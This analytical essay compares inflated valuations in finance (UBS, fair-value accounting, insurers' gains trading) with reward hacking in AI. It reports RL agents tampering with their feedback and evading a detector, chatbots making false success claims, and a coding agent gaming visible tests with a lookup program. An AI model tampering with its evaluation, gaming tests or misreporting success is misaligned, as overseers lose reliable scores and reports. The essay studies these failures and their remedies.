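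### Keeping the agent away from the evaluator's inputs

The general remedy is to base the score on information the agent cannot alter, as banks do with independent price verification. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version in reinforcement learning, called decoupled approval, developed at DeepMind for agents that can interfere with their own feedback.

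At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other, and training uses only that score. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the corruption affects the other action's score.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score is returned. Ordinary training gives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so the agent learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time adds 5 on average to every score. Questions about working then return an average score of 6 and questions about tampering return 5, so working still scores 1 point higher.

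Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. Blocks in the world stored the feedback, and the agents could move them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes and an average true reward of 1.0. The better of two decoupled methods led to tampering in 6% of episodes and an average true reward of 13.7. An agent whose feedback could not be corrupted also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, and averaged 14.8. The researchers also tried penalizing an ordinary agent whenever a trained detector spotted tampering. That agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which often escaped the detector, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

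The guarantee holds only if tampering changes every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own scores. A persuasive answer is much like this, because the supervisor has to read it to score it. The false claim about the television therefore still raises the score even if the chatbot never sends it to a customer. Decoupled approval also requires the supervisor to judge an action's long-term consequences accurately, which supervisors giving foresight feedback cannot do.

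A later Google DeepMind method, *MONA*, also leaves the agent with an incentive to sway its overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximize only its immediate reward, which includes the overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be later. They keep observed outcomes out of the reward because an agent trained on outcomes can learn to manipulate them over many steps. They acknowledge that the incentive to sway the overseer remains and that the method cannot cure flattery.

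Hindsight simulation deals with the forecast more directly, but in Liang and colleagues' experiments the evaluator still read the conversation as well as the outcome, so pleasant wording could still have earned some reward. Hiding the conversation would remove that influence, but in a long project the agent may know more than anyone else about what it has done, and an evaluator who ignores its reports may have little other evidence.

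A partial solution is for the evaluator to use the agent's reports to decide what to check, and then check it at the source. Advani's data offer weak evidence that this helps. False claims of success made up almost half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats independent checking as a hypothesis for the difference, because telecom was the only domain of its kind and may have differed in other ways.

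## Overvaluation without deceit

Keeping an agent away from the inputs to its score removes one cause of inflated marks, but the marks can still be far too high even if everyone is honest. If a firm values many options and picks the one with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one it has overestimated.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a firm can fund one of ten projects. Their true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of such projects lie within 10 of the average. The firm's estimates are unbiased, but each contains an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 10. Because the variances add, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1.

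The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The project with the highest estimate therefore has an estimate about 22 above average. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so half of the 22 is error and the project delivers about 11 above average. The firm has also undervalued the nine rejected projects by about 1.2 each, so its ten estimates are right on average.

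Picking the highest estimate is still the best choice here, since a project picked at random would deliver only the average. The mistake would be to credit anyone with 22. This overestimate grows with the number of options the firm compares:

| Options | Highest estimate | Value delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 22 | 11 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse, and it doesn't depend on the bell curve. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. The estimate for k is at least as high as the estimate for m, and k's true value is no higher than m's. So k's overestimate is at least as large as m's:

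v_k − μ_k ≥ v_m − μ_m

Here v is an estimate and μ is a true value. Because the estimates are unbiased, the right side averages zero, so the left side averages zero or more. The left side averages exactly zero only if the firm never picks the wrong option.

The effect can be large even when the firm usually chooses well. In a simulation with three options, whose true values were one standard deviation of the error apart, the best option was chosen 73% of the time, but the average disappointment was 0.54 of a standard deviation. The 2006 paper gave this figure as 0.22, and Smith and Winkler published a correction the following year.

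### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the firm already knows about how such projects turn out. With normal distributions, the corrected estimate is:

corrected estimate = m + [T²/(T² + E²)] × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true value, T is the standard deviation of the true values, and E is the standard deviation of the errors. If T and E are both 10, the fraction is one half, so an estimate of 22 above average becomes 11 above average, which is what projects with that estimate deliver on average.

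If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction changes how much credit the winner gets but not which project wins. If some estimates are less reliable than others, it can also change which project wins. A project estimated at 22 with an E of 10 falls to 11, while one estimated at 16 with an E of 5 falls to 12.8, so the second project is the better choice.

The lecture *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) raises the objection that the firm needs a source for these distributions. This is a serious difficulty for unusual projects. If the firm believes that true values vary by 20 when they really vary by 10, it will multiply its estimate by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and expect 17 from a project that delivers 11.

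*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also describes a remedy that needs no such knowledge. The firm gets two independent estimates of each project, chooses with one and uses the other as the mark. The second estimate played no part in the choice, so its error averages zero. The choice is slightly worse than if the firm had averaged both estimates before choosing, which would deliver 12.6 instead of 10.9. Double Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, applies the same idea by using one value estimate to pick the best next action and another to value it.

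The two estimates have to be independent. If both appraisers take their assumptions from the client, as Enron's did, their errors may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the mark will still be about 9 too high.

### UBS's top-rated mortgage securities

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down its US debt securities by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. Its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, investigated and reported in *Subprime Crisis* (2008) that $21.7 billion of the write-downs came from one kind of asset that nearly everyone at the bank had considered safe.

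The asset was the top layer of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools debts, in this case mostly securities backed by US home loans, and divides the income into layers called tranches. The lowest tranches take the first losses. The top one, called super senior, loses money only after the others have nothing left. Super senior tranches had the highest credit rating, AAA, and paid so little interest that few investors wanted them. UBS built CDOs and sold the other tranches but kept these. Just before the crisis, it held $50 billion of them.

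UBS's risk models relied on the AAA rating, so they treated the tranches as nearly riskless. But an AAA tranche of a CDO is riskier than an AAA government bond, because falling house prices can quickly wipe out all the tranches beneath it. The models also drew on a short history, which *UBS report lists failures in risk management* describes as five years of fairly steady growth. For some holdings, UBS had bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses, yet it counted them as fully hedged and left them out of its reports to senior management. UBS eventually wrote down about 43% of the $50 billion.

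UBS also lent money to all its businesses on the same favourable terms, regardless of what they bought or how long it might take to sell. Suppose a tranche yields 0.2 percentage points more than a trading desk pays for its funding. Holding $1 billion of it earns the desk $2 million a year. If the bank charged an extra 0.3 points for tying up money in something hard to sell, the desk would lose $1 million a year and have no reason to hold the tranche. UBS did not introduce such a charge, a form of haircut, until the middle of 2007.

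The desk recognized its income from the tranches immediately, but the margins were so thin that it needed enormous holdings to earn much. The bank's risk limits did little to restrict those holdings, because another billion dollars of an asset with no measured risk adds nothing to the total measured risk. Most of the businesses had no cap on the face value of their holdings.

A desk that seeks the best return at a given level of measured risk will tend to end up with the assets whose risk the models understate most. Neither UBS nor the regulator called this an optimizer's curse, but the process is much the same. The main difference is that UBS repeated one error across $50 billion, while the errors in the ten-project example are independent, so a firm that funds many projects can predict its total shortfall fairly well. A Bayesian correction based on the same five good years would probably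 have left most of UBS's error in place.

### Bonuses at UBS

UBS described its pay system in an April 2008 report to shareholders, and the blog post *UBS and the pay problem* (2008) reproduces the report's conclusions. The bank essentially based bonuses on gross revenue after staff costs, with no formal allowance for the "quality or sustainability of those earnings". It did not separate profit due to a trader's skill from profit anyone could have made with UBS's cheap funding. On many trades, UBS counted the profit on the first day, so later losses did not directly affect the bonus. The CDO desk also earned fees of about 1.25% to 1.5% on riskier CDOs, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% on safer ones.

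The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had consciously taken incalculable risks solely for a higher bonus, although this arrangement seems to encourage it. It concluded that the people who built the positions believed in them, noting that they were still adding to them in the second quarter of 2007. That is limited evidence of sincerity, because a cynical trader paid on first-day profit would also have kept buying. The bank's risk controllers shared the traders' confidence, which is stronger evidence because they presumably had less to gain. Even UBS's mortgage analysts, who questioned from early 2007 whether models could value subprime securities, did not expect AAA tranches to suffer.

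The regulator's finding and UBS's account of its pay are compatible. A pay system can favour bad trades that everyone sincerely believes in, because it rewards the desks that find them and gives nobody a reason to look for the mistake. UBS never weighed the causes against each other, so the evidence doesn't establish that pay was the central cause, as Euromoney's *Editors letter* treats it. The regulator's investigation was also not fully independent, because it drew on UBS's own inquiry. The bank's lawyers and internal auditors wrote up that inquiry with outside help, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*.

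### Over-optimizing a reward model

AI developers face the same problem when they use a reward model's scores to choose between answers. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as n grows. Human judgements of so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimized answers against the proxies alone.

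They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the optimized answers with the model's original ones. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.2 for ten answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

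reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Both can depend on the size of the proxy and the data behind it. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score is 0.83 for ten answers, peaks at 1.0 for about 150, and falls to 0.66 for 60,000, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model.

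A falling gold score is worse than the optimizer's curse. In the ten-project example, comparing more options makes the disappointment larger, but the firm still ends up with a better project. Gao and colleagues derive the same correction formula for a proxy with independent, normally distributed noise, and note that such noise alone could never make the gold score fall. They suspect it falls because optimization leads to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length has stopped helping. UBS's models failed in a similar way when house prices stopped behaving as they had in the previous five years.

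*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces the rise and fall with only five possible outputs and no random noise. True reward starts at 0.31, climbs to about 0.68 as selection gets stricter, and then falls towards 0.10, because the output with the highest proxy score is a bad one.

### Data, training time and selection

The amount of optimization that a reward model can withstand depends on how many human comparisons it has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on the true gain in a simplified model:

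gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further optimization can't raise the ceiling and may do harm.

Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with M = 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain closely followed √(ln M), although ln M fitted almost as well. In either case, the gain grows slowly with more comparisons. If it is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. They liken the whole process to choosing among normally distributed options with noisy comparisons, which is very close to choosing among the ten projects.

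Optimizing a proxy reward sometimes brings no true gain. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model was trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but the true reward stayed near zero.

Developers can try to choose the n at which the true reward peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-n the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, under some mathematical conditions. A developer who has some true scores to compare with the proxy's can therefore find the best n fairly easily. Developers can also pick randomly among the high-scoring answers, favoring higher scores, so that no single overestimate decides the result. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026)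 tested this on models that control robots and found only a modest benefit, because selection that is too random wastes useful information in the scores.

### Coding agents on long tasks

Coding agents show a similar gap on large projects. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their programs until those tests passed. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

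Agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every task size, but the gap grew with the length of the program. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. The relationship is loose, with an R² of 0.21. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

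In one run, an agent wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it wrote a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The agent had gamed the tests, but the search procedure kept the lookup program over the compiler only because it picked the highest estimate, which was the score on the visible tests.

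Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built each feature separately and the features failed to work together, as in a database that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, but some of it may exist because the hidden tests are harder. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits that explanation, and newer models may do better still. Showing the agents tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler.

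### Telling selection from deceit

An independent second estimate of the winning option will usually be lower whether the first was a lie or an honest error, so a firm can't use it to distinguish the two. The rejected options are more informative. If the ten estimates were honest, their errors average zero and only the winner looks badly overvalued. An agent that inflates its marks to impress the firm will probably overvalue the rejected options too. The firm can check by funding a few rejected projects at random or by getting independent estimates of all ten.

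The size of the shortfall can also point to deceit. If the firm chooses honestly among the ten projects, the winners should fall short by 11 on average. If they keep falling short by 20, either the errors are larger than the firm thinks or someone is inflating the marks.

Timing can also be evidence of manipulation, but only if the agent doesn't choose the date. The December jump in hedge funds' returns is better evidence than the fall in private-equity funds' rankings after their managers raise money, because those managers choose when to raise it. The most direct evidence is a record of what the agent knew, such as the JPMorgan trader's spreadsheet of unreported losses. At UBS, by contrast, the Swiss regulator found no sign that the risk controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it.

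These tests work less well when selection acts on the agents themselves. A firm that keeps promoting the people with the highest marks may end up with sincere optimists, who overvalue the projects it rejects as well as those it funds. Training has this effect on a model because it makes outputs that the reward model overrates more common. The developer then needs to compare the model's outputs with those from before training, which were not selected for their scores.

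The cause of an overvaluation matters because a remedy for deceit can fail against honest error, and vice versa. Penalties for false reports may deter a liar, but they don't stop an honest firm from choosing the options it has overestimated most. The Bayesian correction works on honest errors, but an agent that knows the firm will halve its estimate can report 44 to get credit for 22. For a reward model, the natural remedy is to collect new human judgements on the outputs that optimization favours. By Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds and retraining the reward model for each adds βd ln k to the final gold score, but it doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise.

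Settlement helps with both problems, since an agent that expects to give back any excess reward has a reason to correct its own estimates. But settlement happens only after the outcome is known, and UBS had accumulated $50 billion of super senior tranches before the losses appeared.

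## The dispute over fair value in the 2008 crisis

UBS's marks were too high while house prices rose. Once house prices fell, bankers complained that marks were too low. They said that accounting rules made them value sound mortgage securities at the prices paid in desperate sales, and that this deepened the crisis.

In *Fair Value Accounting*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, Shaffer (2010) describes the charge against the practice. Few people were buying mortgage securities, so the available prices were questionable. Banks marked their holdings to these prices, which reduced their regulatory capital, the cushion against losses that regulators require. Banks then sold securities to restore the required ratio of capital to assets. The sales pushed prices down further, so everyone had to mark their holdings lower still.

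A small fall in marks can force large sales because banks borrow so much. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 6, and its regulator requires capital of at least 6% of assets. If the marks fall by 1, the bank's assets fall to 99 and its capital to 5. Capital of 5 supports assets of only about 83, so the bank has to sell about 16.

### A model in which sales cause more sales

*Marking-to-Market* (Plantin, Sapra and Shin, 2008) models when fair-value accounting does more harm than historical-cost accounting. Jiang's (2024) lecture slides, *BA 932 Session 11 Fair Value Accounting*, set out the algebra. In the model, many identical institutions each hold loans that will pay v in total, either at date 1 or, with probability d, at date 2. Each institution decides whether to sell at date 1 or hold, aiming for the highest accounting profit at date 1.

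The sale price falls as more institutions sell:

price = δv − γs

Here s is the share of institutions that sell. The number δ is below 1, so a sale brings in less than the loans will pay even if nobody else sells, and γ is how far the price drops if everyone does. Some sellers get out before the price has dropped all the way, so the average seller bears only half of the drop. An institution that holds gets v if the loans pay early, and otherwise has to mark them at the final price:

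selling: δv − γs/2

holding: (1 − d)v + d(δv − γs)

Suppose the loans will pay 100, δ is 0.9, γ is 20 and there is an 80% chance that the loans pay late:

| Share that sells | Selling | Holding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 92 |
| Half | 85 | 84 |
| All | 80 | 76 |

An institution that expects the others to hold should hold, and one that expects them to sell should sell, so either expectation can come true. To find out which will, the model gives each institution a slightly inaccurate private estimate of v. An institution on the borderline between selling and holding then expects half of the others to sell, and everyone sells if v is below:

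(d − ½)γ / [2(1 − d)(1 − δ)]

In this example the threshold is 150, so all the institutions sell their loans at an average of 80, even though the loans would have paid 100. None of them needs the cash, and no borrower has defaulted. They sell because they are judged at date 1. An institution judged on the final payment would keep the loans.

Under historical cost, if the loans are on the books at 100, an institution that holds them reports 100 at date 1, so every institution holds. Historical cost does worse than marking to market if the loans have risen in value to 160, because institutions then sell them for an average of 134 to report the gain. Under marking to market, they would hold.

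Marking does more harm when assets are long-lived, hard to sell, or likely to fall in value. If the chance of late payment is below one half, nobody sells under marking, because a holder bears the whole price drop but only if the loans pay late. If γ falls from 20 to 10, the threshold drops to 75 and everyone keeps loans worth 100. But early scoring is most tempting for projects that are long and hard to sell.

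Allen and Carletti (2006), in *Mark-to-Market Accounting and Liquidity Pricing*, reach a similar result without assuming that institutions care about reported profit. In their model, failing insurers have to sell long-term assets of a kind that banks also own. Cash earns less than long-term assets, so potential buyers hold it only if they can sometimes buy at a bargain. The price in a crisis therefore depends on how much cash the buyers have, and may be far below what the assets will pay. Banks that value their assets at this price can appear insolvent and have to close, even though they could have paid all their debts and would have survived under historical cost accounting.

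Allen and Carletti assume that the banks they study are sound. The models show that marks can ruin a sound bank, but not that this happened in 2008. Whether it did depends partly on how many marks counted towards banks' profits and capital.

### How far the marks reached

In October 2008, Congress ordered the SEC to study fair-value accounting within 90 days. The SEC's *Congressionally-Mandated Study Says Improve, Do Not Suspend, Fair Value Accounting Standards* (2008) reports that fair value did not appear to play a meaningful role in that year's bank failures. It attributes the failures to probable credit losses, worries about asset quality and, in some cases, a loss of confidence among lenders and investors.

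According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009), the SEC found that the financial institutions in its sample held 45% of their assets at fair value, and that changes in value affected income for 25% of assets. National banks were less exposed: their regulator, the OCC, said that changes in value affected earnings for about 12% of their assets, and that changes for another 13% normally went to a separate line of shareholders' equity.

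Laux and Leuz (2009), in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, explain why most marks did not reduce regulatory capital. The table shows the main assets of large US bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks, in 2004 to 2006:

| Asset | Share of total assets | When a fall in value reduced regulatory capital |
|---|---|---|
| Trading assets | 12% | Immediately |
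| Securities available for sale | 15% | For debt securities, only on a sale or if the loss was more than temporary |
| Loans | 47% | For nearly all loans, only once losses were probable |

Banks had a lot of freedom to call a loss temporary. Until the end of 2008, Citigroup recognized none of the losses on its available-for-sale and held-to-maturity securities as lasting. It then recognized $2.8 billion, compared with $19 billion of unrealized losses.

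Mendoza College of Business' *Is fair value really fair?* (2012) describes a study by Badertscher, Burks and Easton of 150 bank holding companies. Most of the write-downs on their securities had no effect on regulatory capital. Almost all the companies had capital of 10% to 12%, and the required minimum was 6%. In the earlier example, a bank that started with capital of 11 could lose about 5 before it had to sell anything.

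The rules also gave banks a reason to keep securities that had lost value. A bank could call a loss temporary only if it intended to hold the security until the price recovered. *Tainted portfolios* explains that if a bank sold some securities at a loss, its auditors could doubt that it intended to hold the rest and require it to recognize the losses on those too.

But losses on a small share of assets can use up a large share of capital. Citigroup lost more than $26 billion on trading in 2008, equal to 19% of its regulatory capital at the start of the year. The large investment banks were even more exposed, with a third of their assets in trading. Laux and Leuz reply that these firms depended on short-term loans from lenders who would have worried about mortgage losses under any accounting rules. This seems plausible, though nobody can observe what the lenders would have done under different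 rules. The evidence is clearer for ordinary banks. Loans made up about three-quarters of the assets of the 31 bank holding companies that failed between January 2007 and July 2009, and trading assets played almost no part.

Laux and Leuz also caution that fair value may have done little damage because banks used it so little. Their evidence therefore applies less to an agent whose whole score depends on estimated values.

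### Were the marks too low?

Many banks did not use the distressed prices. Accounting rules barred the use of prices from forced sales and allowed banks to use models when a market became inactive. Between early 2007 and early 2009, the share of fair-value assets that four major bank holding companies valued at Level 1 (quoted prices in active markets) fell from 34% to 19%. Even before that decline, banks had rarely used Level 1 for mortgage securities.

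If anything, the resulting marks look too high. In July 2008 the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold CDOs with a face value of $30.6 billion for 22 cents on the dollar and lost $4.4 billion on the sale. It had therefore carried them at about 65% more than the buyer paid. Laux and Leuz also cite three studies in which investors valued each reported dollar of Level 3 assets at 20% to 30% less than one of Level 1 assets. This could mean that banks had inflated their Level 3 marks, but investors may also have wanted a discount for uncertainty or feared that banks would have to sell quickly.

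Banks' loan values can be checked without market prices by comparing the losses implied by their accounts with outside estimates. Bank of America's 2008 accounts implied expected loan losses of $47.7 billion, while outside estimates ranged from $83.8 billion to $203.7 billion. The other three large banks that Laux and Leuz examined also reported smaller losses than any outside estimate. But both sets of figures are forecasts, and some of the outside ones came from, or drew on, a deliberately harsh regulatory stress test.

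Market prices may still have been wrong, and Merrill Lynch's buyer may have got a bargain. In April 2008 the Bank of England estimated that an index of mortgage-security prices overstated likely losses by more than 20%. But the index then fell further and was still lower in October 2009, after the worst of the crisis, so the low price in 2008 may not have been a mistake.

However, the critics' argument requires both that prices were low and that banks had to mark their assets at those prices and lose capital as a result. A bank that keeps an asset on its books at 65% above its sale price has mostly avoided this problem, even if the sale price is absurdly low.

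### AIG and Goldman Sachs

Low prices can also drain a firm's cash through its private contracts, because lenders and trading partners often demand collateral based on market values, whatever the borrower's accounts show. Laux and Leuz argue that people easily confuse this effect with that of accounting rules.

The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on super senior CDO tranches, the kind of asset that hurt UBS. Under many of its contracts, AIG had to hand over collateral if the tranches lost market value, even if nobody had defaulted. The investment bank Goldman Sachs was one of AIG's largest customers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, described the dispute between the two companies in its 2011 report.

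In late July 2007 Goldman demanded $1.8 billion of collateral. AIG objected, and within days Goldman reduced the demand to $1.2 billion. AIG paid $450 million in August, and the two firms kept arguing about the rest. They were valuing the same contracts, and both had specialists who knew the market well. But very few of the tranches were trading, so neither firm could cite a market price to settle the dispute.

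Each firm also had a reason to prefer its own number, since a lower mark meant AIG had to pay Goldman more cash. Disputes with trading partners helped expose JPMorgan's false marks, but the AIG case shows that this check is limited, because a trading partner may be biased in the opposite direction.

In September 2008 AIG could not meet its collateral calls and other demands for cash, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. Later that year, a company set up by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought many of the tranches for less than half their face value. After the company sold the last of them in 2012, the New York Fed reported a gain of about $6.6 billion. The prices of late 2008 were therefore too low as forecasts, although government support for the economy probably helped the tranches recover. The gain doesn't show that AIG's much higher marks in 2007 were right.

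### The April 2009 rule change

In April 2009 the Financial Accounting Standards Board made it easier for banks to move assets to Level 3, largely because of political pressure, according to Laux and Leuz. It also changed how banks recognized lasting losses on debt securities. Suppose a bank paid 100 for a bond that now trades at 60, and the bank expects defaults to cost it 10. A lasting loss would have reduced its profit by 40 under the old rule but by only 10 under the new one, as long as the bank did not intend to sell the bond and was unlikely to have to. A bond classed as available for sale still appeared on the balance sheet at 60, but the remaining 30 of the loss no longer counted against the bank's profit or regulatory capital.

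Accounting Today's *Fair Value Accounting’s Role in Financial Crisis Scrutinized* reports on a study that concludes that fair-value accounting did not cause the crisis, but finds that some investors welcomed news of looser rules. These investors may have expected fewer forced sales, and may also have expected regulators to leave weak banks alone, which would help shareholders even if the old valuations were accurate.

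Jiang cites Bhat, Frankel and Martin (2011) as evidence that marking assets to market encouraged distressed sales. They found that banks' holdings of mortgage securities tended to fall along with prices during the crisis, and that this link weakened after the rule change. This fits the model of Plantin and colleagues. But the government was supporting banks and markets in other ways in 2009, so it is hard to tell how much the new rules contributed to the weakening.

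Later research has mostly supported the defence. Leibniz Institute SAFE's *What the financial crisis teaches us about bank disclosure and loss recognition* (2022), by Bischof, Laux and Leuz, reviews this research and finds little evidence of systematic fire sales by banks. Commercial banks seem to have bought more mortgage securities during the crisis than they sold. Merrill Lynch's CDO sale is one of the few alleged exceptions, and the review finds no sign that accounting rules triggered it or that other banks had to use its price. Several banks that failed early, including Britain's Northern Rock, hardly used fair value. Two of the three reviewers also wrote the 2009 defence, so the review is not independent of it.

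The critics' best evidence comes from insurers. *Why Did Financial Institutions Sell RMBS at Fire Sale Prices during the Financial Crisis?* (Merrill, Nadauld, Stulz and colleagues, 2012) compared insurers' sales of similar mortgage securities. Insurers that were short of capital and had recognized fair-value losses sold at much lower prices than the others. Accounting rules therefore probably contributed to some fire sales, but the case that they caused a general collapse of banks remains weak.

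### Scores that depend on other agents' decisions

A mark that is too low can do as much harm as one that is too high. In the model, settlement would have corrected the low mark, but institutions that sell loans worth 100 for an average of 80 no longer hold them by then.

The sale also makes the bad mark look accurate. An evaluator who later compares marks of around 80 with sale prices of around 80 will find no error, because the sellers didn't hold the loans long enough to collect the 100. To detect the mistake, the evaluator would have to follow the loans after the sale or require some institutions to hold theirs to maturity.

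Even an honest and careful evaluator could make this mistake, because the price reflects both what the loans will pay and what other institutions are doing. A similar problem arises in Plantin and Tirole's model when it includes many firms. Jiang explains that each firm's sales make market data worse for the others, but no firm takes this harm into account. Accounting rules can reduce these sales by being somewhat conservative, which in this model means not treating a weak market signal as very bad news.

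By analogy, suppose a developer has 20 AI agents working on long research projects and scores each project partly by how many other agents are still pursuing similar ideas. This could be sensible, since agents may abandon an idea for good reasons. But if a few agents drop an idea because of a temporary setback, the others' scores will fall, and they may drop it too. The developer would then never learn that the idea would have worked. The banking studies don't test this on AI agents, and trained agents may not anticipate one another's decisions as the institutions in the model do.

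The developer could reduce the risk by scoring each project on evidence from its own results, or by not automatically ending projects with low interim scores. But an agent whose score cannot fall until the end may have little reason to abandon a project that really is failing. Similarly, Bischof, Laux and Leuz report that in countries where regulators shielded banks' capital from fair-value losses, banks with such losses were less likely to cut dividends, raise new capital or sell the failing securities in response.

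## What waiting for realized outcomes costs

Lying, optimism and market panic can all distort a mark. One alternative is to reward an agent only for what has already happened. Historical cost accounting, which records no gain until a sale, comes close to this rule. The rule stops an agent from earning reward with an optimistic model, but the agent can still choose which results to realize, and the rest don't affect its score.

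### Selling winners and keeping losers

State regulators judge a US insurer by the ratio of its capital to the capital its risks require. Suppose an insurer has capital of 30 and a requirement of 10, so its ratio is 3.0. The requirement includes 1 for a mortgage security that cost 10, has just lost its good credit rating and would now sell for 6. If the insurer may report the security at cost, selling it would cut capital to 26 and the requirement to 9, lowering the ratio to 2.9. The insurer can report a higher ratio by keeping the security and selling an unrelated bond that cost 10 and is now worth 12. That sale adds 2 to reported capital and raises the ratio to 3.2, although the insurer is no richer.

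If the insurer has to mark the security to market, the loss of 4 has already reduced the ratio to 2.7. Selling the security then raises the ratio to 2.9, because the insurer no longer needs capital to cover it.

Gains trading means selling assets to report their unrealized gains. Ellul, Jotikasthira and colleagues (2015), in *Is Historical Cost Accounting a Panacea?*, looked for it among 1,882 US insurers from 2004 to 2010. Life insurers and property insurers (which cover things like houses and cars) followed the same accounting rules for safe, investment-grade bonds. But when a bond lost its investment-grade rating, a property insurer had to record it at the lower of cost or market value, while a life insurer could usually keep it at cost. Between mid-2007 and the end of 2009, the rating agency S&P downgraded more than 33,000 securities backed by mortgages and other loans to below investment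 grade.

Property insurers were about 3 percentage points more likely to sell an affected security by the end of the quarter, a large difference given that life insurers sold only 6.4% of theirs. Life insurers were more inclined to raise capital by selling securities with unrealized gains. Ellul and colleagues ranked each insurer's government and corporate bonds by unrealized gain. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this ranking raised a bond's chance of being sold within three months by 1.1 percentage points more at life insurers hit hard by the downgrades than at less exposed ones. The average chance was 3.7%.

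Life and property insurers differ in many other ways, so the study also compared life insurers with one another. Some states let their insurance commissioner require market values for downgraded securities, and others left the decision to the insurer. Life insurers in the stricter states sold more of their downgraded securities and did less gains trading, which is better evidence that the accounting rule mattered.

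Life insurers and property insurers differed mostly in how much their behavior changed. In normal times, life insurers avoided selling bonds with large gains, possibly to postpone taxes, and property insurers avoided it much less. By the study's pooled estimates, both types were about equally inclined to sell these bonds during the crisis, which was about three times as large a change for life insurers.

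Gains trading also affected other investors. Corporate bonds on which life insurers had large unrealized gains did worse during the crisis than otherwise similar bonds, presumably because so many insurers were selling them. Historical cost accounting can therefore push down the prices of good assets, even though it may prevent some fire sales of bad ones.

Every gain these insurers reported was real, so an auditor who checked the sales would have found nothing wrong. An AI agent with ten projects could similarly finish the four that are going well and leave the other six open. An evaluator who counted only finished projects would see four successes and no failures.

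### Silicon Valley Bank

Waiting for realized outcomes can also keep a loss out of the score until it threatens the whole firm. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money with it. It put most of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.6% a year, for example, loses about 24% of its price if similar new bonds pay 4.6%.

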